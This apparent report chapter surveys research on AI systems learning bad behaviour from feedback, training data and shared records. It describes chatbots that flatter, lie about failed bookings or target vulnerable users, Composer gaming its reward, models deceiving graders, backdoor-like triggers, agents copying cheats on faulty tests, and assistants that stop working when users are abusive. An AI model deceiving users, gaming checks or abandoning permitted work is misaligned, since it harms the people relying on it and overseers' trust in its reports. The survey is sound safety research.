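A nurse on a ward might ask a robot to record a check that nobody made. If the robot declines, she will probably be annoyed, and a system that learns from her annoyance will be more likely to comply next time. Filtering out unreliable users wouldn't catch this, because her other complaints may be fair.

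### What people praise

One problem with learning from users' praise is that it can follow toxic requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, New York University, 2025) sampled 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each of two collections, WildChat and LMSYS, and used an automatic tool to score their toxicity. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones.

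The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Many users in LMSYS, where people go to test chatbots, were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement.

The difference was small, and the explanation is based on reading examples rather than counting them. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in every group. In WildChat, where people mostly bring everyday tasks, the praised requests were also the best written on average, so much of the praise there was probably deserved.

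Even a slight tendency to praise answers that go along with improper requests matters when training concentrates on praised answers, because praise is rare. Suppose 2% of requests to the care robot are improper. If people praise 5% of the answers that go along with an improper request and 1% of all other answers, then about 9% of the praised answers will be ones the robot should never have given. Refusals of those requests would hardly ever appear among the praised answers, so the praise would not counteract this tendency.

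A developer can reduce this risk by checking whether a request was improper before counting the praise for fulfilling it, or by giving written principles more weight than praise. CleanRM's correction might also help if its clean labels include enough improper requests.

Liu and colleagues also trained models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones. One model improved on a test of short questions, but another scored about the same on that test and got worse on harder questions. Rewriting answers in response to complaints didn't reliably help either, unlike in RLHI. RLHI's filters are probably part of the reason, though the studies differ in other ways too, such as Liu and colleagues' use of a stronger model for the rewrites.

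### Hearts and goodbyes

People approve based on what they see and feel, so training an AI on their approval reinforces whatever raises it. That includes doing the job better, but also flattering people and hiding bad news from them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case in a live product. Users of Meta's AI assistant can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tried each version on at least a million real prompts.

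| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and started ending conversations early. People tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

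This is another case of over-imitation, with the goodbye playing the same role as the star symbol in the debates. The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, which seems too small a gain to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when helpfulness is already high, much as STAR checks what is permissible separately from what is effective.

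### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Goodbyes are harmless, but the same kind of training produced much worse behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

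They used four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful impulse, such as taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure about trying something harmful and rated the chatbot better if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
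- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking case, users tended to give an honest report of the error a thumbs down, but they gave a lie a thumbs up because they discovered it only later, if at all. A care robot could learn in the same way to say it has called the doctor when it hasn't.

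The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so the results don't show how often real people would. They therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The chatbot learned to identify those users from clues in their background. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval if the chatbot can tell them apart, and a profile like RLHI's would make this easier. In a care home, people with dementia would often be the easiest to please with a false answer.

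Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and instead started talking users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather.

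Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores looked the same as before training. To find the problem, a developer would have to look at conversations with the susceptible users rather than at an average across all users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

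The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs-based reward from that of the other changes.

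OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the flattering model. It did well in automatic tests, and a small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. The user trial was a poor way to detect flattery because it relied on the same kind of approval that had gone into the training. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before releases and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

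### Accepted and rejected code

Some products learn from what people do with the AI's work instead of asking whether they liked it. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next change, which she can accept with the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training this feature on live acceptances and rejections, with a new version about every two hours. The system handles over 400 million requests a day.

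They wanted to guard against distracting suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the system gains by speaking up only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones people would have rejected. A care robot that offers help could use the same rule to avoid pestering residents.

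Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two loopholes the agent found during training. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team now counts invalid commands as failures and has changed the reward for edits. It also tests each new version before release.

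Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they are trying to get something done and will notice when it doesn't work. That is reasonable for code, because users can see whether it runs. One of their measures is whether an edit is still in the code later, which is harder to influence with charm than a thumbs up. But relying on users works only if they eventually discover the failure. The users in the booking simulation couldn't see the error when they gave their rating, and a resident may never learn that the robot skipped her two o'clock check.

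They also plan to adapt the agent to particular organisations. This could teach it a company's unwritten coding norms, along with any bad habits its programmers accept.

### Siding with the grader

A system trained on approval may also learn to work out what earns a high score from the person or program grading its answers in training, and do that instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the system's behaviour which of the two it has learned to do.

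In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that hadn't included safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them.

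Each copy then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had read about the grader. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also ran 14 tests on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader on average, but their choices changed much less in conflicts between users, leaders and EU law.

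All of this comes from one training run, and OpenAI trained the model further before releasing it. The added documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody intended. The grader in that run was mostly an automatic check of results rather than a colleague's opinion. Still, a care robot that learns from the head nurse's ratings could similarly learn to seek high ratings. It might knock on every door because residents deserve privacy, or because she rates knocking highly. The difference would show only once it had reason to believe that she had stopped rating or now cared more about speed.

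## Keeping unwanted traits out when the training data contains them

Suppose the best training data for a care robot on a ward is one senior nurse's messages to junior staff. She explains medication rounds more clearly than anyone else, but in nearly every message she also insults the person who asked. Deleting the insulting messages would remove nearly all her explanations, while keeping them would teach the robot to insult people. Training the robot to avoid messages labelled as bad would teach it to avoid her explanations as well as her insults.

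*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a useful trait models still learn when every example that also shows an unwanted trait is deleted. The researchers built six datasets of about 5,000 examples. In each one, 95% of the answers combined the two kinds of trait, such as historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. Models trained only on the clean 5% gained, on average, 56% as much of the useful trait as models trained on a full set of clean examples. Repeating the clean 5% about twenty times raised this to 91%, but on one dataset many of the answers were garbled.

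A language model could instead rewrite each message without the insults. This may well be the best option if the model detects every insult, but it makes the data partly model-written, which creates a separate risk described at the end of this section.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a method that leaves the messages as they are. With the nurse's messages, it would work like this:

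1. The developer writes a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You insult the colleagues you help."
2. She puts it at the start of every training example.
3. She fine-tunes the model as usual to produce the nurse's replies.
4. She removes the instruction before anyone uses the robot.

If it works, the robot explains medication rounds as well as the nurse does, without the insults.

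Tan and colleagues tried this on school maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but used capitals much less.

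They repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often its answers had one trait without the other.

| Instruction during training | Capitals, in English | Spanish, without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The training data contained no English answers in capitals, so the model had separated two traits that it had only seen together. However, these figures come from tests with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." Without "Be concise", the 75% fell to 35%.

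If the wanted and unwanted traits occur in different examples, the developer can add the instruction only to the examples with the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with an instruction to answer in Spanish added to the Spanish half but not the French half. The model then reliably answered in French.

### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the robot has a 0.01 probability of beginning a reply with an insult. Under the logarithmic loss used in behavioural cloning, the loss on that insult is −log 0.01, or 4.61, and training raises the insult's score in proportion to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.11 and that factor falls to 0.1. Most of the remaining pressure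 on the model then comes from parts of the reply that the instruction doesn't make more likely, such as the clear explanation of a dose.

Several experiments support this explanation. An instruction had no effect unless it described the unwanted behaviour, even when the wording was otherwise similar. The researchers also taught Qwen that a character called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then inoculated that model against German, but not a model that had never learned about Alice. A similar test with capital letters gave a weaker result.

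*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that any fixed instruction can make everything a model learns depend on that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from removing the familiar wording, and good traits can weaken along with bad ones. In the GPT-4.1 test, for example, inoculating against Spanish also made the model use capitals less.

### How narrow bad examples spread

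Bad examples can affect behaviour far outside the situations they come from. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

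A model trained on the flawed code could learn a narrow lesson (write flawed code) or a broad one (be an assistant that harms people). *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting that the broad lesson is more stable and fits the training data better. The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. When Betley and colleagues used the same flawed code but changed the users' requests to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, they did not find the broad misbehaviour in their tests.

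Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the broad lesson and found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on bad advice about ordinary subjects was enough to cause misalignment. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

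A small share of bad data can cause misbehaviour that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of the flawed code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. But when told to answer in a code template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% flawed code, and some misalignment remained with 5% flawed code. A care robot trained on a few hundred insulting messages among thousands of polite ones might likewise pass every general test, then misbehave when a junior nurse asks about medication.

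Other results make the danger look smaller. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early avoided it in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill the models were learning. However, that skill was writing insecure code, so early stopping only kept the bad habit from spreading to other behaviour and did not remove the habit itself.

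Wang and colleagues also found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This result is the most relevant to a ward's own records, and it suggests that experiments with invented bad advice overstate the risk. In another of their tests, 200 harmless examples completely reversed the effect of the flawed code. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 such examples, but in only 0.41% of answers with the code template.

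### Inoculation against the spread

Tan and colleagues found that using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" only during training nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets. One contained the flawed code, one showed a model cheating on tasks, and one expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The last result is surprising because nothing in that dataset is harmful.

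The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, because the instruction asked for malice in general. If the developer used the same instruction with the nurse's messages, it might keep the robot from becoming malicious but not from insulting people. To prevent the insults, she would have to ask for them specifically, and she can only ask for a trait that she has noticed and considers wrong.

Anthropic has used the method in its production training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave much more seriously. According to Riché and colleagues, telling the models that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even when the models still learned to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples, so telling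 it that cheating is allowed can also lead it to cheat more during training.

### Instructions that bring the trait back

Inoculation can hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that made GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question had a certain format. To inoculate the model, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the inoculation instruction. More worryingly, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect.

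If a ward manager adds "Never insult your colleagues" to the robot's instructions, the robot might insult them more. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model with instructions similar to the one used in training, including its opposite.

Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's method, helped in some cases. With the inoculation instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions after training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Replacing ordinary words in the instruction with an invented one doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the instruction, or using English synonyms for the invented word, often still brought out the misbehaviour.

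### Inoculation adapters

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. They first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then attach it, keep it fixed, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

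The first adapter's data doesn't have to resemble the mixed data. Examples from an unrelated collection worked about as well as closely matched ones, so a developer could use invented insults instead of collecting more from the ward.

Adapters address two weaknesses of instructions. First, an instruction works only if the model can and will follow it. A model with safety training may refuse to be abusive, so the abuse in the data remains surprising. In one test, where the data combined capital letters with hate speech, the adapter kept the hate speech out of the trained model's behaviour but the instruction didn't. Second, instructions can leave hidden triggers. In three tests where inoculation prompting left strong triggers, the researchers found none with the basic adapter, and an automated search in two of those tests also found none.

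Riché and colleagues compared adapters with inoculation prompting and three other methods on nine datasets:

- **Preventative steering** adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards the unwanted trait during training, then removes the signal.
- **Concept ablation** blocks the internal activity that represents the unwanted trait while the model trains.
- **KL regularisation** penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour on unrelated text.

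The basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the useful trait than inoculation prompting or steering did. A version that learns when to apply the first adapter kept about as much of the useful trait as steering did and suppressed unwanted traits more. Another version kept about as much of the useful trait as ordinary training did but left some clear triggers behind. Concept ablation and KL regularisation did worse on average. Results varied a lot between datasets, and the margins of error are too wide to determine how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

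### Using a few clean examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a way to use the few clean examples that filtering leaves. They give the inoculation instruction only with the mixed examples. They pair the clean ones with a variety of ordinary instructions and repeat those examples until they make up a quarter of the training. The table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for historical background mixed with dangerous sports advice.

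| Training | Historical background | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 16 |
| All examples, no instruction | 84 | 82 |
| Clean 5% only | 40 | 36 |
| Inoculation of every example | 77 | 58 |
| Inoculation of the mixed examples only | 83 | 23 |
| Full set of clean examples | 82 | 27 |

Inoculating every example worked much better against harmless quirks than against harmful advice. In the dataset that mixed French with capital letters, it reduced the score for capitals from 83 to 12. In all six datasets, models trained with the newer method scored lower on the unwanted trait than models trained with standard inoculation. But on financial advice they still gave more harmful answers than models trained on a full set of clean examples, especially when given instructions that resembled the inoculation.

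Deleting the examples with the unwanted trait worked well enough when the useful trait was easy to learn. In one dataset, the model only had to introduce itself as an assistant without flattering the user, and about 250 clean examples taught it to do this almost as well as 5,000 did. A developer should therefore try deletion first and see how much skill is lost.

Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common, but the opposite mistake did little harm. So if it isn't clear whether one of the nurse's messages is sarcastic, the developer should treat it as an insult. However, the researchers introduced these errors at random, and a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle kind of insult.

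### Traits with no trace in the text

All of these methods depend on someone being able to see the unwanted trait in the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that this is not always possible when a language model wrote the data. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers still picked up the preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

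Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how changes in weights affect the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns to match them by reducing the squared error, one training step changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

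Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, the overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves towards it, whatever the data is about. If they start from different weights, J differs between them and the overlap can be negative.

Experiments mostly fit this account. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same model and trained on these sequences named the cat as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of similar tests with small models. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison model did, and the median increase in those cases.

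| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models with different starting weights, but transfer through numbers is usually weak in that case. Transfer through ordinary prose can be stronger. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

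Inoculation can block this kind of transfer if the developer knows which trait to look for. In Tan and colleagues' test, training on number sequences from an owl-loving teacher raised the share of answers naming the owl from 10% to 25%. Adding an instruction that mentioned owls during training prevented the increase, even when the instruction was "You hate owls", but an instruction about loving birds didn't.

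A text filter can't remove a trait that doesn't show in the text. Suppose a care robot has become curt with residents, and a developer uses its task notes to train a successor built on the same model. Removing every curt phrase from the notes might not keep the successor from becoming curt. The developer would also need to check how the old robot behaved, and discard its notes if it behaved badly.

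These experiments don't show that human data carries hidden traits in the same way. The teachers were all language models, and a nurse doesn't share starting weights with a robot that learns from her. Her medication notes may reveal her attitudes through her choice of words, but a filter could detect that wording.

The distinction becomes less clear when a model processes what people wrote. If a language model rewrites the nurse's messages to remove the insults, its own traits could enter the new text. Even choosing which data to keep can pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a model to select 25,000 comparisons from an existing collection of 740,000. The selection was based on how much an instruction to show some trait, such as flattery, changed the model's preference between the two answers in each comparison. Training on the selected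 comparisons made other models flatter users more, although the selecting model hadn't written any of the answers for this purpose. The researchers did this deliberately, but a developer who uses a model to filter a ward's messages should check that model for bias too.

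## Copying within a conversation or a shared workspace

A language model can also pick up bad behaviour after training. The probability of each word it writes depends on its context, which is everything it reads while it works, such as its instructions, a nurse's messages or a shared log. This is often useful, because a care robot that reads three handover notes can write a fourth in the same format with no change to its weights. But if the three notes record checks that nobody made, the fourth may also record checks that nobody made.

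A simplified calculation shows why filtering the training data gives limited protection. Suppose the robot has learned that 5% of night logs are padded, meaning that staff copied readings from one hour to the next. An entry repeats the one before it with probability 0.8 in a padded log and 0.1 in a careful one. Each repeated entry therefore makes the odds of a padded log eight times higher. After three repeated entries, the probability that the log is padded is 96%. If the robot continues the log in the same style, it will repeat the last reading 77% of the time, compared with about 14% at the start of the shift.

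Suppose a filter had removed padded logs from the training data until only one log in a thousand was padded. Three repeated entries would raise the probability to only 34%, but five would raise it to 97%. Real models don't necessarily calculate like this, but the example shows how a few entries in the current log can outweigh a well-filtered training set.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people in public threads on X, so its context includes whatever they have posted there. Late on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone, context and language of a post. Another told it to "reply to the post just like a human", and a third said that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok went on to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours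 before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. It concluded that the instruction about tone had led Grok to "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread", including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions. If its account is right, no filter on the training data would have caught the fault. Copying may not explain everything, though, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

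On ordinary days, Grok seems to have rarely copied hostility. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Many of these came after a user asked Grok to play a crude character or swore at it. In one case, a user cursed at Grok for not explaining why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok gave a correct explanation full of swearing.

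The true rate is probably higher. The classifier found no attacks on anyone's identity, although the period includes 8 July. X may have deleted the worst posts before the researchers could collect them, and the researchers sampled fewer threads that month.

### Rude people

A third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a report covered in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that more toxic users got more toxic answers on all five platforms studied, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. This doesn't show that the chatbots copied their users, because a request for an obscene story, for example, will raise the toxicity scores of both the user's message and the answer.

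Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, ran a more direct test, using five real arguments about parking that people had filmed and put on YouTube. They gave ChatGPT each turn of an argument, with the context, and had it respond. They then scored every turn for impoliteness:

score = 2 × (insulting or threatening formulas) + (impolite words) + (1 if aimed at "you") + (scaled length)

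Before the adjustment for length, "idiot" scores 3 because it is both a formula and an impolite word. As the arguments went on, ChatGPT increasingly matched the rudeness, though often with sarcasm or insinuation instead of open insults. Euronews (2026) reports that it threatened to key a car in one reply.

Five arguments are a small sample, and the people in them never heard ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT was also standing in for someone in a quarrel, which is a different role from helping a rude user. OpenAI told Euronews that the model was GPT-4o, which the company has since withdrawn.

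Newer models may respond differently. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with scripted messages that began with a harmless request and escalated to sustained abuse over five turns. By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation half the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 31% of the time. Four models never ended it, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which always said they were still available but did any work in only about one in six replies. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44 of 48 conversations.

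The researchers didn't measure whether any model insulted the user back, so the study doesn't show how often newer models copy abuse. It does show another risk for a care home. If a robot stops work when a nurse swears at it, it hasn't copied her, but a resident may still be waiting for help.

### Dishonest people

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments, with thousands of participants, on people who could use an AI system to cheat (Scientific American). In some experiments, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. When they reported the roll themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to 16% when they could delegate the report by giving an AI a vague goal, such as maximising earnings, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans*. Language models were also far more willing than human partners to carry out dishonest requests.

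These experiments tested whether an AI follows a dishonest person's request, which is different from copying their example. A robot might refuse when a nurse asks it to record a missed check as done, yet start making false entries after reading a month of hers. The best evidence on copying a colleague's dishonesty comes from experiments in which the colleagues were also AI agents.

### An accepted cheat in the team's record

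*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents and no human participants. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agent could report the fault or submit honest work that failed, but its instructions forbade any shortcut that made the test pass. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected".

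In live teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of the example, because some problems may have tempted no agents to cheat, leaving only honest work to see. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated.

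| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

The 44% for Luna was largely due to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 6% of Luna agents with an empty record cheated. A care home could create the same problem with software that accepts any form with every box filled in. The robot would learn that a false entry counts as a finished check, even before it saw a colleague make a false entry.

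Marking a cheat as rejected only partly prevented copying, and most agents in one experiment still copied it. In another, an AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Probably one reason is that even a rejected cheat shows a method that works. An "accepted" label also suggests that cheating is allowed, and agents often mentioned this in their written reasoning.

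Cheating also carried over to new tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The carryover depended on staying in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see six neighbours' work, none of it labelled. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always carry over.

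### What a teammate says

A teammate's words affected agents less than an example in the record did. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), 1,260 agents worked on similar problems in teams of three, after reading that their earlier attempts had failed. A scripted fourth agent then either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had reported the fault, or stayed silent. The table shows how often the real agents cheated.

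| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Some models already cheated so often that their rate could hardly rise, and GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message because it submitted its work first. DeepSeek, which usually tried an honest solution before the teammate's message, changed the most. These agents also had different tasks, so they couldn't reuse a colleague's solution as easily as Vaid's agents could.

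Some agents treated the single message as a norm. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal or common after reading the message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One Kimi agent called cheating "the team norm", mistaking one colleague's remark for a rule that the whole team accepted. This is another case of over-imitation, but of a harmful habit.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on small open models could lead agents built on stronger commercial models to cheat. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in their tests. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, so developers should test their chosen model on the kind of records it will read.

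### A hundred agents and a shared library

In a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, agents copied cheating even though the researchers hadn't planted a cheater among them. Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board and message each other, and the system added every accepted proof to a library they could all read. The Next Web reported the result in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

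In the first hour, the agents proved 37 conjectures honestly. Then one found a shortcut that the automatic grader accepted, and others learned it from the library. Within 27 minutes, they had gone through the remaining 34 problems.

- 9% of the agents cheated and dismissed the rule.
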